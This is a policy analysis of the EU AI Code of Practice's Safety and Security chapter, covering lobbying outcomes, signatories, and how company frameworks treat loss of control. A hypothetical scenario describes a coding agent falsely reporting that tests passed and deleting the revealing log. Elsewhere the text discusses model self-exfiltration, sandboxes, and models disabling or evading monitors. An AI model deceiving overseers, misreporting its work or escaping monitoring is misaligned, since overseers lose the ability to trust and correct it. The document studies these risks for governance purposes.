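The providers asked the chairs to delete Measures 12.3 and 12.4, which covered the storage of model weights and access to them. They argued that other laws already protect intellectual property, including weights, and that revealing storage locations could help attackers. Microsoft instead asked for more flexible measures based on technical standards.

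A detailed checklist can go out of date, but a court cannot retrieve weights that a thief has already copied, and intellectual property law does not help against a model that copies itself. The worry about locations also seems exaggerated, because under the second draft companies had to keep an internal register and were not to publish details that would weaken their security.

The chairs kept both sets of protections, including encryption, access controls and limits on how fast data can leave. Such limits can be effective. Copying one terabyte of model weights through an interface limited to one gigabyte a day would take about 1,000 days. The providers had more success in changing the wording. They had criticised the terms "algorithmic insights" and "non-controlled devices", the rule that weights must sit on dedicated devices, and the phrase "once available and practical". None of these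 appears in the final security measures. Companies may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The final text treats the model as a possible threat. The glossary's definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by AI models, with "model self-exfiltration" (a model copying its own weights out of secure storage) as an example. Signatories must reduce this risk by running models in sandboxes (isolated environments) or by using an equivalent measure. To guard against sabotage, they must also check training data for signs of tampering. The corresponding measure in the second draft specified only background checks and training for staff.

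The new protection has limits. A sandbox is less effective for an agent that needs access to real servers for its work. The security duties also do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead, but an escaped copy of the weaker model would still be outside its developer's control.

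### Incidents and near misses

A near miss is when a serious incident could have happened but did not. The second draft only encouraged companies to report near misses. According to Microsoft, the third draft required companies to track, document and report them. Microsoft asked for this reporting to be voluntary, because the scope was unclear and the Act covers only confirmed incidents. A company that had to report every blocked attempt to misuse its model could easily overwhelm the AI Office with reports and have fewer people free to respond to real emergencies.

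For loss of control, however, near misses may be the only warning. If a model tries to copy its weights and the sandbox stops it, nobody is harmed, but the AI Office would surely want to know. A narrower duty to report attempts at self-exfiltration or sabotage would have answered most of Microsoft's objection.

The final text is a compromise. A near miss alone does not require an incident report, but a report on a serious incident must include related patterns, such as data on near misses. Companies must also consider near misses when identifying risks, and may have to update a Model Report after one.

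The rules on reporting incidents became stricter. The second draft required reports "without undue delay", but the final text sets deadlines. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes self-exfiltration, within five days of learning that its model was involved. Because the deadline covers self-exfiltration, it would be hard to argue that a model which copied itself to another of the company's servers caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

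### How each request fared

| Request | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper: more flexible testing during training | Assessment at milestones set in advance | Assessment had to start during development | Lighter tests at points the company chooses | Partly met |
| Joint paper: no rules on internal deployment | Assessment before and during internal use | Assessment had to start during development | Full assessment required only before release; risks of internal use must be acceptable | Partly met |
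| Joint paper: no fixed six-monthly re-evaluation | At least every six months | Numerical targets dropped | Every six months for the most capable models, unless nothing has changed | Partly met |
| Joint paper and Microsoft: optional external evaluation | Required if the company cannot rule out added risk or lacks expertise | Required, and harder to avoid | Required, with two exemptions | Refused |
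| Joint paper: API access only for outside evaluators | Work towards grey- and white-box access | Emphasis on grey- and white-box access | Deeper access "as appropriate"; an API is enough after release | Partly met |
| Joint paper: delete two measures on protecting weights | Detailed rules on storage and access | No objection in Microsoft's April paper | Most rules kept, with looser wording | Refused |
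| Microsoft: no early adequacy assessments | Framework check within four weeks of notification or every six months | Check for each model, four weeks after notification | Framework check every 12 months after release, or sooner if needed | Met |
| Microsoft: no system-level scenarios | Tests in the planned system | System-level scenarios required | Tests must match expected use and tools | Refused |
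| Microsoft: voluntary near-miss reports | Encouraged | Required | Required only as part of a report on a related serious incident | Partly met |

### An example: deception before release

Three months before a model's planned launch, an AI company gives it to its engineers to use as a coding agent. In the sixth week, an engineer discovers that the agent reported passing tests it never ran and deleted the log that would have shown this.

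Under the second draft, the company would have had to assess the model for loss of human oversight before the engineers received it. That assessment might have revealed the deception. If it had not, the engineer's discovery would have given the company "major reasons to doubt" the earlier results, and it would have had to reassess the model without waiting six months. It would also have had to follow the conditions in its own framework for stopping development or deployment.

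The company would probably not have had to tell the AI Office straight away. Nobody was hurt, reports of near misses were voluntary, and the Model Report was due only at release. The draft's commitment on notifications mentioned "substantial systemic risks where appropriate", but none of the four measures under it explained when such a notification was due.

Under the final text, the company can start internal use without a full assessment. It must run lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which could include giving staff access. Once it knows about the deception, it may keep using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

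It is less clear whether the discovery requires a deeper investigation straight away. Under the measure on continuous assessment, that decision depends on the lighter tests, monitoring after release, and serious incidents. An engineer's chance discovery before release is none of these. The company could hardly ignore the discovery in good faith, because it has to assess risks continuously and interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, but no provision deals with this situation directly.

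Under the final text, the company's duties increase as release approaches. Deception is part of the definition of loss of control, so the company must examine it in the full assessment. The company would probably also need outside evaluators, because it could not easily call the model "similarly safe" after finding this behaviour. If it trains the behaviour away, its Model Report must explain the limits of that fix, including whether the training has made future deception harder to detect.

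The AI Office would then learn about the problem around the time of release. If the company cancelled the launch but kept using the model internally, it would not have to send a Model Report.

### Which requests would have affected loss of control most?

The requests for fewer repeat evaluations, no early adequacy assessments and optional external evaluation would have weakened the duties for every listed risk to a similar degree. Deleting the protections for model weights would mainly have increased the risk of misuse, by making the weights easier to steal, but it would also have made it easier for a model to copy itself.

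This does not fit the misuse hypothesis, which implies that the providers would have supported the rules against theft. They seem instead to have disliked detailed, costly or intrusive duties in general.

The requests on deep access, system-level testing, training milestones and near misses would have harmed oversight of loss of control more than oversight of misuse. A test for deception or resistance to shutdown loses much of its value when it is run through an API, after training and without a realistic workplace around the model, while a test for malware still works reasonably well under those conditions. The developers cited security, cost and legal scope, and these reasons are plausible enough to explain the requests without a hidden motive.

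The objection to rules on internal deployment, if accepted, would probably have weakened the duties on loss of control the most. Before a model is released, the main dangers are theft, misuse by staff and loss of control, and the rules on model weights already cover much of the danger of theft. The providers gave this objection only one sentence, so it was probably not one of their priorities.

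## Who signed the Safety and Security chapter, who refused, and what reasons did they give?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, objecting mainly to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, mainly because of its legal scope. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

None of the company statements discussed here mentions loss of control, either as a reason to sign or to refuse. These findings come from the Commission's list of signatories, the companies' announcements and press reports that quote them.

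### Who signed, and when

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's public list of signatories contained 21 companies, plus a separate note that xAI had signed one chapter. Besides the six large developers, the list includes IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and smaller firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA. A small firm's signature is little evidence of its views on loss of control, because the Safety and Security chapter matters only to developers of the most capable models.

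The Commission does not give a signing date for each company, so the dates below are mostly those of public announcements.

| Developer | Date | Chapters signed | Risks named in its statement | Reservations in its statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | By 11 July 2025 | All three | No statement discussed here | No statement discussed here |
| OpenAI | 11 July 2025 | All three | None | Too much attention to regulation; rules should be simpler for start-ups |
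| Meta | 18 July 2025 (refusal) | None | None | Legal uncertainty; measures beyond the Act's scope |
| Anthropic | 21 July 2025 | All three | Catastrophic risks, particularly from weapons | Standards must stay flexible |
| Google | 30 July 2025 | All three | None | Copyright, slower approvals, trade secrets |
| Microsoft | 31 July 2025 | All three | None in the published quotation | The AI Act needs simplifying |
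| xAI | 31 July 2025 | Safety and Security only | None in the published quotations | Copyright; harm to innovation from the other parts |
| Amazon | 1 August 2025 (first official list) | All three | No statement discussed here | No statement discussed here |

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit and OpenAI the second, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Most of the others announced their decisions in the last two weeks of July. They had reason to hurry, because the AI Office had promised to publish the signatories' names on 1 August, the day before the legal duties began to apply. Kroet (2025) reported that the first list had 26 companies.

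The list has shrunk since then. For example, Accexible was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but not in September. It may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed it. The large developers all stayed on the list, even after the Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026.

### Which risks did the signatories mention?

Of the four largest American signatories, only Anthropic named a specific risk when it announced its decision. It wrote that the Code's safety frameworks would cover catastrophic risks, "particularly" those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That wording does not exclude other risks, and later in the statement Anthropic referred to the Code's whole list, writing that the industry was "still developing best practices for assessing the systemic risks identified in the Code" and that different risks need different methods.

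That remark applies to loss of control at least as well as to weapons, since tests for deception are probably less mature than tests of biological knowledge. But Anthropic did not say which methods it meant. It used the point to argue for flexible rules, citing its own safety policy, which it had revised several times after learning from using it.

OpenAI's announcement named no risks and was mostly about data centres, education and European start-ups. "Too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation," it wrote. OpenAI said that signing reinforced safety measures it already had, including its framework for severe risks and the reports it publishes with major models. It made its signature conditional on the AI Board's approval of the text.

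A year later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) restated the company's support for the Code and this time discussed one risk, cybersecurity, in detail. It explained that skills which help defenders find weaknesses "can also create new misuse risks" and described a programme that gives trusted defenders access to OpenAI's cyber models. The post does not mention the possibility that a model might act against its developer's wishes.

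Google's reservations were about business. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said the final text was better than the first version, but worried about departures from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals" and requirements that expose trade secrets. The last two concerns could refer to safety duties, because outside evaluators may delay a release and learn confidential details, but they could equally refer to other parts of the AI Act. Google still signed in full, without opting out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

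Microsoft took longer to commit. On 18 July its president, Brad Smith, said it would probably sign but still had to "read the documents", according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). On 31 July Nanna-Louise Linde, who heads its European government affairs, said Microsoft's reasons for signing were to "further build trust in Microsoft AI models", support the European AI industry and show that it complies with EU law (quoted in CIO Dive, 2025). She added that the Act would benefit from simplification.

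The companies gave two concrete examples of risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Both concern misuse, which slightly supports the misuse hypothesis. But Google and Microsoft mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control, so their announcements aren't evidence that they preferred to discuss one over the other. The announcements were for customers and politicians, who probably cared more about investment than about the Code's appendices. OpenAI also had a practical reason to write about cybersecurity in 2026, because it was promoting a product for defenders.

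### xAI signed the safety chapter and rejected the others

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter. Its statement, quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, began with the words "xAI supports AI safety". It went on to say that the other parts of the Act and the Code contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported.

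The Decoder summarised this as a reluctant agreement to support the Code, which makes xAI's commitment sound broader than it was. xAI must still comply with the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but the Commission expects it to show compliance by other means.

xAI's objection was clearest on copyright. It was less clear about what else it disliked, because "other parts" could mean the Transparency chapter, other sections of the AI Act, or both. It did not complain about the safety duties or the list of risks in the published quotations.

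The Transparency chapter mainly requires a developer to document its model on a form. This is much less work than the Safety and Security chapter requires, so the choice to sign only Safety and Security is surprising if companies simply avoid the heaviest duties.

Every signatory of the chapter takes on all four listed risks, so xAI could not accept safety duties for weapons and leave out loss of control. Its signature shows that the loss-of-control entry did not stop the company from signing, but not that xAI considered the entry important or would have included it in a list of its own.

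### Meta refused the whole Code

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said this "over-reach" would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe, and that Meta shared the concerns of European businesses that had criticised the rules.

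Kaplan's objection is about legal scope. In the quoted remarks, he did not name copyright, any of the four listed risks or any particular safety duty. He may have had the Safety and Security chapter in mind, since he referred to frontier models and the other two chapters also cover less advanced ones. But he could have been describing the combined effect of all three chapters.

Meta could have signed part of the Code, as xAI did. If it had objected only to loss of control, or to the list of risks in general, it could have signed only the Transparency and Copyright chapters. It refused all three chapters, so either it had some wider objection or it saw too little benefit in a partial signature.

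Doubts about the risks may still have contributed to Meta's refusal, since the company had told German ministries a few weeks earlier that the feared systemic risks had not materialised. However, Kaplan did not repeat this claim in July, and it was about systemic risks in general, not loss of control in particular.

Other large companies had complaints like Meta's and signed anyway. The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, called the final Code's demands disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Google and Amazon signed within three weeks.

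Meta is willing to sign some voluntary EU codes. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, announced that the company would sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, and said it had been working on such labels since February 2024. That code deals with matters such as deepfakes, so signing it does not change Meta's position on the Safety and Security chapter. The two codes are easy to confuse because the one discussed here has its own Transparency chapter.

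### Where do the main Chinese developers stand?

The Commission's September 2026 list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models) or the makers of the Kimi and GLM models. None of these companies explains in the documents discussed here why it did not sign, so we cannot infer from their absence whether they object to the entry on loss of control, another part of the Code, or signing any EU document.

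Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese business news site, comes closest to an explanation, though it concerns the separate code on AI-generated content, which Chinese model developers also stayed out of. It says that signing to expand in Europe might provoke Chinese restrictions on sending the weights of advanced models abroad, but that staying out means higher compliance costs in Europe and a loss of influence over the rules.

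The article presents this reasoning as analysis and does not attribute it to any company. Even if the reasoning is right about the labelling code, it may not apply to the Safety and Security chapter, which would also require a developer to give outside evaluators access to its models. That requirement could make a Chinese company more reluctant to sign, but no company has said so publicly.

These developers do have customers in Europe. The Huxiu article reports, for instance, that Siemens is building Qwen models into its software for managing products. It correctly warns that publishing a model's weights does not free a developer from the Act's duties on systemic risk. However, it says those duties apply to frontier models with 70 billion parameters or more, while the Act's presumption of systemic risk depends on training compute.

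We would need to know how a Chinese model was trained before concluding that its developer must assess loss of control under the Act. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. With 30 trillion tokens, the same model would be above it.

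### Does signing mean accepting loss of control as a risk?

The list of signatories may not show which companies accept loss of control as a real risk and which reject it. Microsoft had asked the chairs to take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list of risks, and it signed in July even though they had not. It may have changed its mind or been satisfied by the revised wording, but it could also have signed while still thinking that the entry did not belong there. Any signatory could think the same about loss of control.

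Officially, signing the Code also means less than agreeing with it. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission said only that providers "signal their intent to adhere" to the Code by signing.

Companies may also have signed for the legal advantages. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently, which gives members regular contact with their regulator.

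Whether a company signed is not reliable evidence of what it believes about loss of control. For example, one company might consider loss of control a fantasy but sign because testing for it costs €2 million a year, while designing and defending an alternative to the Code would cost €3 million. Another might take the risk very seriously but refuse because it already runs stricter tests and does not want to redo its paperwork in the Code's format.

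The legal advantages don't fully explain who signed, because they were also available to Meta, which turned down all three chapters, and xAI, which turned down two. Each company presumably weighed these advantages against the burden of complying, which varied from one to another. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the Code built on or reinforced their existing safety practices, which suggests that the Safety and Security chapter was relatively easy for them to accept. For xAI, the burden of the copyright rules seems to have outweighed the benefit of legal certainty.

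Political pressure may also have influenced the decisions. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused, which shows that a large American company could decline, but others may have been less willing to risk a dispute with their regulator.

xAI's signature is modest evidence against the idea that developers will make a special effort to avoid duties on loss of control. xAI could easily have rejected the Safety and Security chapter, which contains those duties, but it signed that chapter and rejected the other two. Meta's refusal is less informative because it rejected all three chapters, two of which have nothing to do with loss of control.

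In the Commission's view, Meta must address loss of control even though it refused to sign. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission said providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including loss of control. The Commission did not limit this to signatories. Meta could still dispute that reading of the Act, but the AI Office can now ask for its technical documentation, evaluate its models and order it to make changes.

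## How do signatories and non-signatories treat loss of control in their own safety frameworks?

A company's signature on the Code is a poor guide to how its safety framework treats loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed, cover the risk by name, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, covers much of it as misalignment. But Meta, which refused to sign, now has detailed tests for loss of control, and Mistral, which signed, has not published a full framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba have neither signed nor published one.

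These findings come from three outside assessments and the companies' public documents, which can leave things out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, only summarizes the framework that the company maintains for the Code. For Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the comparison relies mainly on a December 2025 review, so later versions of their frameworks could change the findings.

### What the frameworks covered when the Code came out

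*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and reports on individual models. For most of the measures, the study found relevant passages from at least five companies. Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative released it on 11 July 2025, one day after the Commission published the Code.

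They did not judge whether any company complied. A relevant passage can commit a company to much less than the draft demanded, so we can't conclude that companies already did most of what the Code would require. But the drafters evidently did not invent most of these duties.

The best evidence on loss of control comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, but only xAI and the South Korean company Naver listed loss of control by name. Google DeepMind listed misalignment.

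Five of the other nine companies covered automated AI research or self-improvement: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Magic. The Code treats this as a possible source of loss of control, but a company can measure this ability without assessing whether the model would deceive anyone. Meta's policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

This evidence fits the misuse hypothesis better than the lobby papers do. When companies chose the risks themselves, almost all chose weapons and few chose a model's own tendencies. They may have chosen what was easiest to test. Some of the framework versions METR compared are older than the Code, so its table mostly shows where companies started.

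METR also wrote an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) in the voice of a hypothetical developer, so readers could mistake it for a company's framework. METR released it into the public domain so that anyone could copy it. The November 2025 version marks which passages come from the Code, from Californian law or from neither. It adopts the Code's four listed risks and repeats the Code's definition of loss of control almost word for word.

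The template is not evidence that any developer adopted those categories. METR also warned that it did not consider the template state of the art or believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Four frameworks compared

By mid-2026, four of the largest developers had documents covering loss of control or something close to it. California gave them a second legal reason to write these documents. Since 1 January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks.

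| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Safety and Security chapter? | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Google | No |
| Document | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework, first published December 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 |
| Is loss of control a tracked risk? | Yes | Yes, together with AI sabotage | As part of "machine learning R&D and misalignment" | Yes |
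| How the company describes the risk | Almost the Code's definition, with additions from Californian law | Sabotage by AI and loss of control | Misalignment that could cause significant or severe harm | Humans lose control and cannot feasibly regain it |
| What triggers action | Three tiers of autonomy, deception and evasion | Tiers of capability | One level for stealth, others for automated research | Simple tests of capability, then harder ones |
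| Are propensities measured? | The tiers describe capabilities only | Testing includes deception | They count when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable | Yes, with example limits on two benchmarks |
| Does it cite the Code? | Yes | Anthropic presents it as its answer to SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" | Not in its account of scope and risk management | No |

OpenAI changed its coverage most visibly. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last revised three months before the Code came out, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI kept that framework and added a second document to meet its legal obligations in Europe and California. The second document covers all four risks on the Code's mandatory list, including loss of control.

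In the new document, OpenAI defines loss of control in almost the same words as the Code but names fewer possible origins. It includes misalignment, deception and self-improvement, but omits self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. OpenAI may cover these in its full framework, but readers of the public version would not learn that the company has to consider power-seeking models.

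OpenAI's definition also includes autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This addition is not in the Code but follows the wording of SB 53, so OpenAI uses the same entry to address both.

Anthropic also separates its legal and voluntary commitments. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document for SB 53 and other rules. The compliance framework covers "AI sabotage and loss of control". The voluntary policy, which Anthropic updated in February 2026, has a related threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, so Anthropic also addresses the subject voluntarily.

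Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides severe risks into misuse on the one hand and automated AI research and misalignment on the other. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) drew attention to loss of control in the previous version, from September 2025. METR noted that Google DeepMind then had a separate set of "critical" levels for misalignment.

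The April 2026 version merges misalignment with automated research. It has critical levels for research ability, but only a "tracked" level, a new and lower category, for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). A model needs a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough, if it reaches a critical level but not if it reaches only the tracked level.

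This looks like a demotion for misalignment, although Google DeepMind introduced tracked levels to catch significant risks earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, considers it an improvement overall but points out that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control more narrowly than the Code in one way. It counts only cases where humans have no feasible way of regaining control, so a failure that engineers can reverse would not count. But the definition is also broader, because it covers losing the ability to "contain" a system as well as the abilities in the Code's definition, which are to direct, modify and shut it down.

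Meta then focuses on two ways control could fail. A company might lose the ability to judge a model's safety before release, because AI development outpaces its tests or the model behaves differently when tested. Or it might lose the ability to monitor a model in use, because the model disables its monitors or learns to evade them. Meta chose these two because many routes to catastrophe would have to involve them, and because it thinks it can measure them.

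It lists two other failures as needing more research: people gradually losing the ability to oversee AI, and a model escaping by copying its own weights or acquiring computing power. This gap is serious because even an excellent monitor on the original automated engineer won't help if a copy is running on a server that nobody at the company knows about.

### What would make a company act?

The Code's Measure 4.1, which METR quotes in its comparison, requires signatories to define their risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and lets them "additionally incorporate model propensities". A signatory can therefore comply with this measure even if none of its tiers mentions how often a model deceives people, although it must consider propensities when it identifies risks.

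OpenAI uses that freedom. In its first tier for loss of control, a model deceives only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to. In the second, the model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by software that reads its written reasoning. In the third, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement. It promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not attach a fixed response to each tier.

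Google DeepMind considers propensities at a later stage, after a model reaches the tracked level for stealth. The company can still accept the risk if the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm. This applies to external releases and to high-risk internal use.

Meta starts with fairly simple tests. One is whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Another is whether it can carry out a side task that conflicts with its main task while still doing the main task well. A model that passes any of these tests must take harder ones, which test, for example, whether it can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta or bypass a monitor undetected.

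Meta also sets example limits on propensities for models that reach certain checkpoints. A model should score at least 40% on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and at most 50% on a benchmark called Agent Misalignment. If the second figure is the share of scenarios in which a model misbehaves, a model could misbehave in half of them and still pass. Researchers design such scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so that model would not necessarily misbehave half the time in ordinary work. The 50% limit is still lenient, and Meta says it may revise it.

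Two examples of automated engineers illustrate how these rules would work in practice. The first can hide a forbidden side task from all of its developer's monitors, but testers have seen it do so only in experiments designed to elicit this behaviour. The second often lies in its maintenance reports, but anyone who opens the logs can tell.

OpenAI would probably put the first model in its second tier, because its tiers depend on what a model can do. Google DeepMind might find that the model had reached the stealth level but accept the risk because the model showed so little tendency to use that skill. Meta would move the model to the harder tests.

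If a model lies clumsily, its deception would not move it out of OpenAI's first tier or reach Google DeepMind's level for stealth. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, is the only one of the three with a published numerical limit that might apply, its limit on honesty. The model would have to meet that limit if it could also do two hours of software work, as a useful automated engineer probably can.

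The three companies also address internal use of their models, which the providers' joint paper had argued should be free of rules. OpenAI covers it "in some cases", where a model might get round oversight. Google DeepMind weighs misalignment risks before high-risk internal deployment, but misuse risks only before external deployment. Meta promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.

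While making these promises, companies have become less willing to stop development. Meta's first framework required it to stop developing a model at the critical threshold, but the new one allows it to continue with sufficient safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Three of these four companies signed the Code, so signing did not prevent companies from weakening their commitments.

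### The other developers

| Developer | Signed the chapter? | What its public framework covers on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Loss of control, as one of two main categories of risk |
| Microsoft | Yes | "Advanced autonomy", including automated AI research |
| Amazon | Yes | Automated AI research |
| Mistral | Yes | No full framework published |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework published |
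| Alibaba | No | No framework published |

xAI's framework, dated 20 August 2025, divides AI risk into malicious use and loss of control. On paper, that gives loss of control more prominence than it has in any other framework here. According to METR, xAI relies on numerical benchmarks much more heavily than most companies do. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

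Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks cover abilities that could lead to loss of control but do not name the risk. Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical levels using qualitative descriptions, and Amazon sets thresholds beyond which it applies safeguards. As signatories, both companies must assess loss of control. They may do so in unpublished documents, since the Code calls for a public summary only where one is necessary.

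The same caution applies to Mistral. The Future of Life Institute urged it to publish a full framework and wrote that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. If Mistral has a model in the systemic-risk class, it must give the AI Office a framework that covers loss of control, but the public cannot check what that framework contains.

Alibaba has not published a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute credited it with disclosing more about its models' misalignment than its peers do. The existence or length of a company's framework therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well the company tests its models.

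### What the Future of Life Institute's grades add

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades for AI companies twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

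| Developer | Signed the chapter? | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | No | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | No | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
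| xAI | Yes | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The five signatories average about 1.6 points and the four non-signatories about 0.9. Scores vary far more among the signatories than between the two groups' averages, so the gap is weak evidence that signatories take safety more seriously. Signatories hold the top three places and also last place. Meta rose from sixth to fourth without signing, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh after signing the safety chapter.

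The index is also a slightly circular test of the Code's influence, because signing the Code is one of the index's 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the evidence behind an earlier round, also compares company frameworks with the Code's own measures, so a company could score better just because it organised its framework around the Code.

The index's closest grade to one for loss of control is "existential safety", which covers companies' strategies for controlling very advanced AI, their internal monitoring and their safety research. No company scored above D+. The institute mentions Meta's new provisions on loss of control among the constructive attempts in this area, but the panel judged those attempts "entirely inadequate".

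Small differences between grades probably mean little. Only five companies answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and a company that discloses little can look worse than it is. The index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

### Why did Meta add loss of control?

Less than a year before Meta published its new framework, it told German ministries that the feared systemic risks had not materialised. The framework does not cite any law as a reason for the change and does not mention the Code or SB 53, but we can compare its text with both.

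Meta's framework appears to follow Californian law more closely than EU rules. It treats a model as "frontier" if its training took at least 10^26 operations, which is the figure in SB 53, while the AI Act's threshold is 10^25. Its three areas of risk (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) also resemble the Californian list. Both lists omit harmful manipulation, which the Code requires signatories to address.

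The promise to send authorities summaries of risks from internal use is another sign. SB 53 requires such summaries. METR added a section on internal-use reports to its template in November 2025, in the same version that added SB 53 as a source.

Other passages in Meta's framework seem closer to the Code. Its definition of loss of control contains the Code's three verbs in the same order. Its rule for updating the framework is closer still, and nearly the same as the Code's rule for signatories. Meta will act when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been materially undermined", and otherwise at least every twelve months.

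Meta refused to sign the Code but had good reason to borrow from it, because using the Code's wording makes it easier to show the AI Office that Meta complies with the Act. The Code may therefore have influenced Meta's framework. But compliance cannot be the whole explanation, because a framework written mainly to satisfy the AI Office would hardly have left out manipulation.

California's SB 53 is probably a better explanation than the Code for why Meta's framework has a section on loss of control, though the Code may explain some of the wording. The dates fit only loosely, because SB 53 had already been in force for three months when Meta published the new version. Meta released that version with a safety report on its model Muse Spark, so the launch of a more capable model may also have been a reason.

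Anthropic also seems to have written its framework for California's law, SB 53, first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with that law. The framework covered loss of control from the start, but Anthropic's announcement in December 2025 did not mention harmful manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic's description of the same framework included harmful manipulation, which completed the Code's list of four risks.

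### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

The Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. The documents discussed here do not give the contents of those requests, so it is unclear whether any concerned loss of control. The documents also do not record any fine, model evaluation or order to change a model because of loss of control. The Commission's clearest statement on the subject remains its announcement that providers of the most advanced models must address the risk.

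It is too early to expect much more. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply, and investigating something as technical as deception would take months. The frameworks published by June 2026 predate these enforcement powers, so they can only show how companies prepared for them.

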